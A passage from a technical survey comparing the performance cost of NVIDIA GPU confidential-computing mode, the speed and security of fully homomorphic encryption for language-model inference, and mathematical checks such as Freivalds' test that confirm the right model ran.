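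Two other groups tested the older H100. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* is by Yang, Sonji and Jog of the University of Virginia. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) is by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym, who used Google's cloud. Chrapek and colleagues are at ETH Zurich, and Intel gave them funding and hardware.

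These studies all assume that the protection works, and Asad and Grunseid say so explicitly. Wang and colleagues left Secure Boot off, and Yang and colleagues ran the GPU in developer mode, which a customer's attestation check should reject. A fast result isn't evidence of good protection, because leaving out a safeguard also saves time. For example, server processors would be slower if their memory encryption also guaranteed freshness.

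CC mode also makes measurement harder. It restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. CUDA's usual timing function can then return negative durations. Earlier jobs can also leave the GPU in a bad state. Asad and Grunseid first measured a 16% loss on a workload that lost only 2% after a reboot. Many of the B300 figures come from single runs, and Yin and Wang have since returned their machine. Differences of two or three percentage points between studies therefore mean little.

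### Arithmetic is almost free, but crossings are not

Yin and Wang found that, with encryption on, a B300 ran large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work, at 99.8% of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications started by a single command took 7.038 seconds instead of 7.029. The GPU has already decrypted the data in its protected memory, so its cores work on it as usual. One test of memory access ran 9% slower, but Yin and Wang give no specific cause.

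CC mode slows data transfers between CPU and GPU. A program normally sent data to the B300 at 55.5 gigabytes per second, but at only 11.3 in CC mode. CC mode also stops copies from overlapping. Programs often issue copies through several streams, which are separate queues of GPU work. Going from one stream to sixteen cut the average time of a 32-byte copy from 17 microseconds to 13 with CC mode off, but the time stayed at about 40 with it on.

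Opening more CUDA contexts does help. A context is the state a program keeps on the GPU, and one program can open several. In this test on an RTX PRO 6000, one context moved about 5 gigabytes per second and 24 together moved about 35.

A third change affects copies that are meant to run in the background. Normally the program starts the copy and continues immediately, but in CC mode it has to wait until the transfer finishes. This causes some of the largest losses in the decode phase.

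### What the AES instructions contribute

The CPU does its share of the encryption in software, using its AES instructions. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, one Intel Xeon core ran AES-256-GCM at about 13.9 gigabytes per second. Encrypted transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, or 72% of the core's speed. The current software handles each GPU's encrypted session on a single core, so extra threads don't help. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU fell to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

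When Yin and Wang disabled AES-NI and PCLMUL (an instruction that speeds up the calculation of GCM's tag), the combined transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. Disabling just the newer vector versions, which process several blocks at once, reduced the speed by only 3.4%. The basic instructions are essential, but faster ones would barely have helped in this test because something else in the transfer path was limiting the speed.

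Encryption speed matters more when a program makes one large copy at a time. In Asad and Grunseid's test, a core spent about 77% of the time encrypting during such copies. On the older H100 server that Yang and colleagues used, with its clock fixed at 2.1 gigahertz, one core encrypted 3.36 gigabytes per second and transfers peaked at 3.03, so encryption accounted for nearly all of the limit on transfer speed.

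Gu and colleagues left open which of CUDA's data is encrypted, and an experiment by Asad and Grunseid helps answer that. They probed OpenSSL's decryption function on their B200 machine while copying 8.25 gibibytes from GPU to CPU, and counted 17,505 calls covering 8.44 gibibytes. This is good evidence that bulk data leaves the GPU encrypted, though it doesn't show who else might hold the key.

### A decode step, worked through

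Asad and Grunseid's imitation model serves eight requests at once. Each decode step involves about 181 kernel launches and ends by copying the chosen tokens back to the CPU. In a separate test, they found that one launch takes 3.45 microseconds with CC mode off and 15.7 microseconds with it on.

When the program launched every kernel individually, the step took 2,644 microseconds with CC mode off and 6,358 with it on, a rise of 3,714. The launches should contribute:

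181 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,217 microseconds

That is 60% of the rise, which leaves about 1,500 microseconds to explain.

A second version of the test helps to locate the missing microseconds. It captured the whole step in one CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that the CPU can start with a single command. The time then rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, or 4%. The graph version does the same arithmetic and the same copy at the end, so those can account for at most about 89 of the missing microseconds. The other 1,400 disappear along with the individual launches, so they must come from launching in some way, adding nearly 8 microseconds per launch to the 12 already counted.

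Asad and Grunseid's own figures don't support their claim that the 12-microsecond overhead accounts for the whole rise. However, they call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 per launch when all eight GPUs worked as one protected group. Verma and Drean measured 26 microseconds on a B300, compared with 7.4 with CC mode off.

Queueing is probably another part of the explanation. On the H100, Yang and colleagues found that launches took 1.42 times as long on average, the wait between launches was 1.43 times as long, and the wait between a launch and the start of its kernel was 2.32 times as long. A simple launch test may miss some of this waiting. Nobody has broken down the B200 step in enough detail to say how much each part contributes.

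The 60% may be too high, because a CPU can launch the next kernel while the GPU is still working on the last one. With CC mode off, 181 launches take about 624 microseconds of CPU time, yet the step is only 144 microseconds longer than the graph version, so most of the launching overlaps with the GPU's work. With CC mode on, the launches take at least 2,842 microseconds, which is more than the roughly 2,500 the GPU needs for the whole step, so the GPU has to wait.

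This is why larger models and bigger batches of requests slow down less, because each kernel runs for longer and hides more of the launch time. The same effect probably also explains a disagreement about vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, so it still makes about 185 launches per step. With eight requests on a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a rise of 2.28 milliseconds per step, close to 185 times 12 microseconds. Yin and Wang tested vLLM with 128 requests on a B300 and found that turning graphs off slowed vLLM equally with CC mode on and off, so they ruled out launches as the cause and attributed the slowdown to copies.

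### Is the setup cost 3 microseconds or 330?

Asad and Grunseid report a fixed overhead of 3 to 6 microseconds for small transfers, while Yin and Wang report roughly 330 microseconds for every crossing. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

The 3 to 6 microseconds are only the CPU time spent in the cipher. At the speed Asad and Grunseid report, a complete 4-kilobyte copy takes about 31 microseconds. Yin and Wang also measured 31 microseconds for similar copies into memory that the program had already set aside, compared with 25 when CC mode was off.

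The 330-microsecond figure applies to copies for which PyTorch, the software library underneath vLLM, allocates fresh memory each time. vLLM makes six of these copies per decode step. They took 1,389 microseconds on average in CC mode and 32 without it, and they accounted for nearly all of the slowdown that Yin and Wang profiled. Allocating fresh memory is slow in a confidential virtual machine because converting a private page into a shared one involves the hypervisor. Yang and colleagues found that allocating this kind of memory took 5.7 times as long on the H100.

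Allocation can't explain the whole delay, however, because vLLM got no faster when Yin and Wang changed it to reuse a permanent buffer. Part of the 1,389 microseconds is probably time spent waiting behind other transfers, which a profiler counts as part of the call. Yin and Wang inferred the 330 microseconds from timings inside the virtual machine, without tracing the driver. That figure can't apply to every crossing, though they claim it does, because their own 32-byte copies took only 40 microseconds in total.

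### The results side by side

Most studies divide the difference in speed by the faster speed, but Wang and colleagues divide it by the slower one. For a job that takes 50% longer, the first method gives a 33% loss and the second gives 50%. The table converts the figures to throughput lost relative to CC mode off. It includes two older Hopper studies, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025).

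| Source | Hardware | Model and configuration | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, 256-token answers | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, stock SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% or about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same, 256-token answers | 14% |
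| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 1–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Four models of 26 to 35 billion parameters, vLLM | 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | 1 B300 | Gemma 4 31B, vLLM, 8 requests at once | 11–22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, vLLM | 30–57% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 10–17% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4–8% |
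| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H100 or H200 | Three models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, vLLM | 0–9% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Three small models, swapped in and out of GPU memory | 31–41% |

The serving software makes the biggest difference. After each decode step, it must copy the new token from the GPU to the CPU. Stock SGLang (another open-source serving program) requests this tiny copy in the background while it prepares the next step. In CC mode the copy request blocks, so the next step isn't ready when the GPU finishes. With 64 inference requests, Asad and Grunseid measured a drop in GPU busy time from 74% to 57%. Verma and Drean used serving software that NVIDIA had adapted to CC mode and measured an overhead of only about 1% per token in the best case.

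The overhead also depends on the load. On eight B300s, Verma and Drean found that the delay between tokens rose by 118% for a single request with a short prompt and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. Speculative decoding, in which a model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, adds exchanges between CPU and GPU. It raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from about 21–26% to around 70%.

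Faster GPUs tend to show larger percentage losses, because they finish the arithmetic sooner while the crossings take about as long as before. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300 with the same workload, although they had to use different versions of vLLM. Slower hardware is one reason the early Hopper studies found single-digit losses. Zhu and colleagues' result of nearly zero for a 70-billion-parameter model is also less impressive than it looks. They had compressed the model to fit on one GPU, and it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, which left plenty of time to hide any overhead.

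Hopper's overhead is not always small either. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in CC mode but kept improving up to 40 without it. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues measured much larger losses because their test repeatedly loaded models onto the GPU, sending all the weights across the encrypted link each time.

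NVIDIA's headline describes performance as nearly identical, "up to 98%" of normal. The table shows losses of 2% to 7.5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 1% to 3.6% for prompts of 8,192. NVIDIA ran the comparison without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up communication between GPUs. For customers who normally use that option, switching to CC mode could cause a larger loss than the table shows.

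### Software fixes

Since much of the loss comes from software written for ordinary GPUs, changing that software can recover much of the lost speed. The simplest change is to turn off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which is meant to overlap one step's output with preparation for the next. In Yin and Wang's tests with 128 requests on a B300, this raised throughput in CC mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Throughput with CC mode off and asynchronous scheduling on was 4,522, so the change recovered 57% of the gap. The gain isn't dependable, though. It was only 6% in a second set of runs at the same load, and it vanished at 512 requests.

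A better fix keeps the overlap but moves the blocking copy to a separate worker thread, so the main thread can continue. Yin and Wang did this in about 30 lines of code. At 512 requests, throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 with CC mode off, which closes about half the gap. They report recovering up to 92% of the gap, but this seems to be a mistake, because 92% is the patched version's speed as a share of normal speed. They could not repeat the test before returning the machine, but a version for the H200 improved throughput by 6–7%.

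The patched SGLang that Asad and Grunseid tested uses the same idea. The figures in their headline comparison, a drop from 35–39% to under 1%, are not fully comparable because the first comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and the second from a 72-billion-parameter one. They also report that the worker thread cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the speed without CC mode. NVIDIA lists this fix among its own optimisations, along with wider use of CUDA graphs and a replacement for the unreliable timers that software uses to choose the fastest kernels.

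Loading a model shows the largest improvement. GPT-OSS-120B has 59 gibibytes of weights, and vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to put them on a B300 in CC mode. Yin and Wang reduced this in stages:

- reading the files with eight threads took 57 seconds
- a faster existing loader took 36 seconds
- spreading the transfer over a pool of eight reusable CUDA contexts took 20 seconds
- preparing the contexts in advance and closing them afterwards took 8.4 seconds

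Slow loading software, rather than encryption, caused most of the 287-second delay, although the paper presents the difference as a 34-fold slowdown that CC-aware software can undo. At the 11.3 gigabytes per second measured for a single context, the encrypted transfer would take under 6 seconds. The paper gives no loading time with CC mode off for comparison. The 8.4 seconds also leaves out about 9 seconds that the loader spends setting up contexts before the timed part and closing them afterward. The result is still useful to a cloud company, which can start or replace a confidential server much sooner.

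### Traffic between GPUs, and training

Software can do less to reduce the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Large models often use tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the work of each layer and then combine their results. On Blackwell, the GPUs exchange these results over encrypted NVLink connections. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth of large transfers by 11–18% and increased the time for small writes between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

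Encryption slows the prefill phase most, because that phase combines results for the whole prompt at once. A long answer spreads this delay over more tokens, so the loss on MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 14% with 256-token answers to about 1% with 2,048-token answers in the same series of tests. A hospital that wants a short summary of each record would see a loss closer to the higher figure. Using fewer GPUs can also reduce the loss. With four B200s instead of eight, it halved to 1.5%, and the model still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

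CC mode on Blackwell also stops the NVLink switches from adding up results. The switches are outside the trusted boundary and cannot read the encrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the addition.

Training involves a lot of traffic between GPUs. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 10–13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with a mixture that included 8-bit numbers. Verma and Drean found larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models on eight GPUs. Throughput fell by 18–21% when they updated all the weights, and by 30–32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less arithmetic per step, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

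Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean's results make that doubtful, because their H200s, which don't encrypt NVLink, slowed down about as much as their B300s. In CC mode, small exchanges between GPUs took 9–13 microseconds longer on the H200s and 10–15 microseconds longer on the B300s. Verma and Drean suspect the GPU's firmware spends this time setting up each operation, but they could not check because the firmware is closed.

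## Mathematical guarantees: computing on encrypted data with accelerators

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital doesn't have to trust the GPU and its closed firmware with the patient's record, because the server never decrypts it. Only the hospital holds the key, and it decrypts the answer itself. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) puts no limit on how long the server can compute. Kun (2026) states in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that unless someone breaks the cryptography, the server learns nothing about the inputs, the outputs or any value in between.

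The drawback is speed. The fastest systems need about 20 seconds and eight GPUs to process a 128-token prompt with a small language model. One GPU working on unencrypted data takes a few hundredths of a second.

### Hiding a number behind noise

Most work on encrypted language models uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, set out its formulas. To encrypt a message m under a secret key s, the client picks a random number a and a small random error e, and sends the pair

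(a, b), where b = −a·s + m + e (mod Q)

"Mod Q" means keeping only the remainder after division by Q. Anyone who knows s can compute a·s + b (mod Q), which gives m + e, the message plus a small error.

CKKS does this with long polynomials, but single numbers can show the idea. Let Q be 1,000, so that only the last three digits of any result are kept, and let the secret key be 7. The client first multiplies each message by a scale of 10, so that small errors affect only the last digit.

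- To encrypt 2, the client picks a = 123 and an error of +1. Then b = −861 + 20 + 1 = −840, which is 160 mod 1,000. The ciphertext is (123, 160).
- To encrypt 3, it picks a = 456 and an error of −2. Then b = −3,192 + 30 − 2 = −3,164, which is 836. The ciphertext is (456, 836).

The server adds the two pairs and gets (579, 996). The client decrypts this as 579 × 7 + 996 = 5,049, keeps 49, divides by the scale and reads 4.9, or about 5.

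Multiplication works because decryption is a simple formula in s, and the server can multiply two such formulas without knowing s:

(a₁s + b₁)(a₂s + b₂) = a₁a₂·s² + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)·s + b₁b₂

The three coefficients are 88, 788 and 760. The client computes 88 × 49 + 788 × 7 + 760 = 10,588 and keeps the last three digits, 588. The scale is now 10 × 10 = 100, so the answer is 5.88, or about 6.

The product has three parts, while each original ciphertext had two, and further multiplications would add more. To prevent this, the client gives the server an evaluation key, which contains an encryption of s² under s. The server uses this key to convert the product back into a pair, a step called key switching.

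The errors make the scheme secure. Without them, an attacker who knew a few messages could find s by ordinary algebra. Finding s despite the errors is a problem called learning with errors, which nobody knows how to solve at realistic sizes, though nobody has proved it hard either. The toy version gives no protection, since an attacker can try all 1,000 keys. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) point out a further assumption, called circular security, that it is safe to publish an encryption of the secret key under itself.

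### Running out of room, and bootstrapping

Addition only adds the errors, here +1 and −2. Multiplication multiplies each error by the other message, and the two errors by each other. The exact product is 600, but the result is 12 too low, because 20 × (−2) + 30 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −12.

Multiplication also makes the numbers grow. If the server multiplies the result by the encrypted 2 again, the true value is 588 × 21 = 12,348, but working modulo 1,000 leaves only 348, which is wrong. CKKS postpones this by rescaling. After each multiplication, the server divides both the ciphertext and the modulus Q by the scale, so 588 mod 1,000 becomes about 59 mod 100. Each multiplication uses up one level of the modulus, and when the levels run out, the server cannot multiply any more.

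Bootstrapping restores the levels. The server treats the exhausted ciphertext as if it had a much larger modulus. For example, the pair (123, 160) decrypts to 21 with a modulus of 1,000, but to 1,021 with a modulus of 1,000,000. The larger modulus makes room for more computation, but it also leaves an unwanted multiple of 1,000 in the message. The server removes this multiple under encryption by evaluating a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by 1,000, without seeing the message or knowing how many thousands to subtract.

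Evaluating that polynomial uses up levels. In the configuration *Cerium* uses (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), bootstrapping consumes 33 levels and leaves 18 for useful work. Bootstrapping in CKKS also adds a little error, so it restores room for computing but does not remove the noise. Another scheme, TFHE, does reset the noise. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how TFHE uses the encrypted number as an index into a table and extracts the answer as a fresh ciphertext with a small error. But TFHE handles one number at a time, whereas a CKKS ciphertext holds thousands.

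### A language model made of additions and multiplications

CKKS is well suited to multiplying encrypted data by a model's weights. The other functions in each layer are harder because they involve exponentials, division and square roots. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, replace these functions with polynomials, each accurate over a chosen range of inputs. Under the error bound they use, doubling the width of the range can double the degree of the polynomial needed, and so increase the number of levels and bootstraps.

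Language models make this worse because a few of their internal values are much larger than the rest. Park and colleagues shrink the range by putting extra tokens in front of the prompt to stabilise the values that follow, and by rotating the model's internal coordinates so that a large value spreads over many positions.

Fan and colleagues set their ranges by running the model on sample text and adding safety margins, but a future prompt could still produce values outside those ranges. A polynomial can then return wildly wrong results, and the server can't detect the error because the values are encrypted.

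### Where the time goes

In Jayashankar and colleagues' configuration, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,446 bits. At that length, a ciphertext takes about 24 megabytes to hold 32,768 numbers, which would take 64 kilobytes in an ordinary 16-bit format. The ratio is worse in the decode phase, because one token of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is a list of only 4,096 numbers and leaves most of a ciphertext empty.

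No processor can multiply 1,446-bit numbers directly, so the software splits each coefficient into about 50 remainders, each from dividing by a different 28-bit prime. Multiplying two polynomials term by term would then take 4.3 billion multiplications per prime. A number-theoretic transform (NTT), a Fourier transform for whole numbers, converts the polynomials into a form that the server can multiply position by position. The transform takes 16 rounds of 32,768 small steps called butterflies. Each butterfly multiplies one number by a constant, then produces two results by adding the product to a second number and subtracting it from that same number. The two numbers may be neighbours or half a polynomial apart, so the transform moves a lot of data for little arithmetic.

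The weights also grow when encoded for FHE, from about 16 gigabytes to 112 terabytes for Llama-3-8B. Jayashankar and colleagues found repetition in the encoding that let them compress this to 982 gigabytes without loss. Evaluation keys take another 10 to 50 gigabytes.

*FHEmem* (Zhou, Nam and colleagues, 2023) identifies the same obstacles: larger data, wide multiplications and complicated data movement. A CPU has too few arithmetic units for this work and needs several instructions for each modular multiplication. A GPU has thousands of units, but the low-precision matrix circuits that make it fast at AI are poorly suited to exact modular arithmetic. Basic FHE operations also finish in 5 to 10 microseconds on a GPU, so kernel launches take up a large share of the time, as they do in CC mode.

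The slowest part of a model depends on how efficiently the implementation multiplies matrices. In *MOAI* (2026), the listed operations for one token in one layer of Llama-3-8B add up to about 24 seconds of GPU time, 18 of them spent multiplying by the weights. Yu and colleagues started from *Cachemir* (2026), whose matrix products are much more efficient, and attribute more than 70% of decoding time to the non-linear functions.

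### What accelerators change

Special-purpose chips for FHE change the arithmetic circuits, the memory and the layout. One example is Intel's Heracles, described in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. Its 8,192 parallel lanes have circuits for modular addition, subtraction and multiplication, and for butterflies. For memory close to the lanes, it has 64 megabytes on the chip, enough for two of the 24-megabyte ciphertexts above, plus 48 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The lanes sit in an 8-by-8 grid of tiles, with data paths that suit the transform's long-distance exchanges. Because the order of operations in FHE doesn't depend on the data, a compiler can plan in advance when each piece of data has to arrive.

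These ideas come from academic designs. F1 (2021) handled mainly short computations, and CraterLake (2022) extended the approach to long ones with repeated bootstrapping. Jayashankar and colleagues note that the published speeds of CraterLake and its successors come from simulations, because nobody had manufactured the chips.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried to get such hardware built through its DPRIVE programme. Intel and Microsoft planned to design and verify the basic circuits first, then combine them into a chip with a full set of software, according to their announcement, reposted on TechPowerUp. Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) traces Heracles to this programme, begun five years earlier.

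Intel demonstrated the finished chip in February 2026. By Intel's figures, Heracles was 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon on seven basic operations. In the live demonstration, a voter checked an encrypted ballot against an encrypted database. Root.cz's *Intel předvedl čip pro výpočty se šifrovanými daty* reports that this took 14 microseconds on Heracles and 15 milliseconds on a Xeon, and that 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes instead of 17 days. The 17-day figure assumes that the Xeon checks one ballot at a time.

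Heracles's lead over a GPU is probably much smaller than its lead over a CPU, since Yu and colleagues ran their own encrypted Llama-3-8B about 26 times faster on an A100 GPU than on a Xeon CPU. Intel's published results for Heracles don't include a language model, and the chip's 48 gigabytes of memory would hold only a twentieth of the compressed weights that Jayashankar and colleagues use. Commercial chips are further behind. Evertiq's *SemiFive secures design win with Niobium for FHE accelerator* (2026) reports a contract of about $6.9 million to develop such a chip for Samsung's 8-nanometre process.

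Software for ordinary GPUs has improved quickly. Cerium, built by Jayashankar and colleagues, merges small operations into larger kernels and launches them as CUDA graphs. A bootstrap takes 472 kernels in Cerium, compared with 1,490 in the hand-tuned library Cheddar. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the division of work among several GPUs. Software for Google's TPUs is less advanced. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, the CROSS library speeds up basic operations on TPUs but does not run whole models.

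| System | Task | Speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heracles | Seven basic FHE operations | 1,074–5,547 | 24-core Intel Xeon W7-3455 |
| Cerium, 8 B200s | FHE benchmarks | 1.06 | CraterLake, simulated |
| Cerium, 1 A100 | Bootstrapping and a small image classifier | 1.21 | Cheddar, 1 A100 |
| TurboFHE, 1 A100 | BERT-Base, a small text model | 24.5 | THOR, an earlier GPU program, 1 A100 |
| TurboFHE, 8 RTX PRO 6000s | One layer of Llama-3-8B | 1.24 | Cerium, same GPUs |
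| Fan and colleagues, 1 H100 | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 4.5 | THOR's method, same GPU |
| Yu and colleagues, 1 A100 | Llama-3-8B, one output token | 1.6 | Cachemir's method, same GPU |

Jayashankar and colleagues needed eight of NVIDIA's largest GPUs to match one simulated chip from 2022, and their implementation was still 4.4 times slower than Cinnamon, a newer multi-chip design. Their conclusion that software alone can close the gap between GPUs and specialized chips therefore seems too strong. Adding GPUs also helps less than one might hope, because some steps in a bootstrap combine the remainders for different primes, so GPUs that share the work have to exchange data. The bootstrap by You and colleagues ran only 1.63 times as fast on eight H100s as on one.

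### Speed and accuracy on language models

In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) used GPUs to run GPT-2 on encrypted data. Since then, several groups have moved to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the largest models in the CC mode tests.

| Source | Model and task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
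| You and colleagues | The same | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 8 B200s | 43 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | The same | 1 B200 | 241 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 366 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4,096-token prompt, last 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s |
| Park and colleagues | The same, each output token | 8 RTX 4090s | 33 s |
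| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one output token after 512 | 1 A100 | 311 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one output token | 1 H100 | 544 s |

You and colleagues also cite a slightly faster time than their own for Sylph, a later system from Park and colleagues' project, which took 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s.

Jayashankar and colleagues also timed the unencrypted model, which processed the prompt in 0.02 seconds on one B200. Encryption made it about 12,000 times slower on the same GPU. Newer software from You and colleagues reduces the ratio to roughly 3,000 on an H100. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), puts the gap at about four orders of magnitude. The gap in cost is probably wider, because these tests handle one request at a time and an ordinary server processes many together.

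The slowdown is worse for decoding. An A100 can read 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory in about 8 milliseconds, which is roughly the minimum time per token for a single unencrypted request. Yu and colleagues' 311 seconds per token is about 40,000 times as long, though they estimated it by adding up separately measured parts of the model. At that speed, a 256-token summary for the hospital would take 22 hours. Park and colleagues' system would take about two and a half hours, but it encrypts only the last 128 tokens of the prompt, perhaps a hundred words, so the rest of the record would have to be public.

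To generate text, a system has to choose each next token and feed it back into the model. Most of these systems leave out this step, so the client usually decrypts the model's scores, picks a token and sends it back encrypted, once per token. Kanpak and Unat estimate that this would keep a client online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens from GPT-2 small. In their system, the server chooses each token under encryption, so the client can disconnect until generation finishes.

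This partly explains why Kanpak and Unat need 544 seconds per token for a model with a small fraction of Llama's parameters. Slow bootstrapping explains more of it, since each token takes 1,072 bootstraps of 0.368 seconds, or 395 seconds in total. You and colleagues bootstrap in 0.019 seconds on the same type of GPU. The two configurations differ, but with bootstraps that fast, Kanpak and Unat's system might take under three minutes per token.

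Accuracy is a smaller problem than speed. Yu and colleagues found that their approximations raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.6% on average over five datasets. An older approximation method, which looks up all non-linear functions in small tables, raised it by 30%. Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted BERT-Base scored 69.3% on a reasoning test, the same as the unencrypted model. However, Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the systems they surveyed ran a standard model without changes and kept the whole prompt encrypted.

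### Which trust goes and which remains

The hospital no longer has to rely on the first six assumptions about the server to keep the record secret. An operator who copies the memory, probes the wiring or installs malicious firmware will find only ciphertexts, and a back door in the chip would expose nothing more. Timing also reveals little, because the sequence of operations depends only on public facts such as the length of the prompt. The operator does learn that length, the model used and the number of tokens generated.

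The seventh assumption, that the cryptography holds, now carries all the weight. It covers learning with errors, circular security and the choice of parameters.

FHE does not protect the answer from tampering. In the toy example, an operator can add 10 to the second number of (123, 160). The new pair, (123, 170), decrypts to 31, so the operator has turned an encrypted 2 into a 3 without the key. An operator could also run a cheaper model, and a faulty chip could corrupt the result by accident. Jayashankar et al. and Fan et al. exclude malicious servers from their threat models and assume an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. The hospital would need a separate way to check the answer, which the next section covers.

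A dishonest server might also threaten secrecy if the hospital is careless. A known attack on CKKS recovers the secret key from decrypted results, because their small errors contain information about the key. Kanpak and Unat rule out this attack on the grounds that the client never returns a decrypted result. A hospital would break that condition if it complained to the model's owner about a garbled summary and sent the summary back.

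The hospital's computer holds the secret key and the original record, so malware there defeats the scheme. That computer also has to split the text into tokens and convert the tokens into lists of numbers before encryption. For Llama-3-8B, the conversion requires a table of about a gigabyte from the model. If the model's owner supplies the software for these steps, the hospital has to inspect or trust it, much as it would a program inside a TEE.

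These systems do not protect the model's weights from the server's operator, because the weights are stored there unencrypted. A model owner who rents machines would still need something like CC mode to keep the weights secret, though the overhead of CC mode would hardly matter when computing on encrypted data is already several thousand times slower.

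## Mathematical and statistical checks that the right model ran

A provider can violate inference integrity by running a cheaper model, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, or cutting the answer short. An intruder on the server can also alter the weights or change the answer on its way out. The hospital sees only the finished text, which will usually look competent whether or not any of this has happened.

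Mismatches seem to be common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial services offering Llama models with the published weights and found that 11 produced output statistically incompatible with them. That doesn't prove dishonesty, since an unusual software setting might have the same effect. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that routing services, which pass requests on, may secretly pick a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that safety evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

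Attestation addresses this with a signature from the chip. The alternative is to check the computation itself.

### Freivalds' test

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose a server returns a matrix C and the provider states that C = AB. In a test that Freivalds published in 1977, the checker draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which requires only multiplying matrices by vectors.

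For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (2, 5), the checker gets Br = (40, 54) and A(Br) = (148, 336), while Cr = (148, 341). The second entries differ, so the checker rejects C. It would have missed the error only if the second number in r had been zero.

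The general bound has the same basis. If C is wrong, some row of C − AB has a nonzero entry. Once the other numbers in r are fixed, at most one value of the number that multiplies this entry makes the row's errors cancel. If the checker draws each number at random from a set S in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime, then

Pr[A(Br) = Cr, although C ≠ AB] ≤ 1/|S|

Repeating the test k times with new vectors reduces the bound to 1/|S|ᵏ. A correct product always passes.

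For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the test needs three matrix-vector products, each taking 4,096² (about 16.8 million) multiplications, for a total of about 50 million. Multiplying the matrices by the ordinary method takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, which is about 1,400 times as many.

### Slalom: a small TEE supervising a fast GPU

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used the test to get around the slowness of early TEEs. SGX ran on CPUs, which were far slower than GPUs, and could protect only 128 megabytes of memory without severe delays. In Slalom, an SGX enclave controls the inference but sends each linear layer, which multiplies its input by the weights, to an ordinary GPU in the same machine. The enclave checks the result, applies the non-linear functions itself and sends out the next layer. In VGG16, an image classifier, the non-linear functions were only about 1.5% of the computation.

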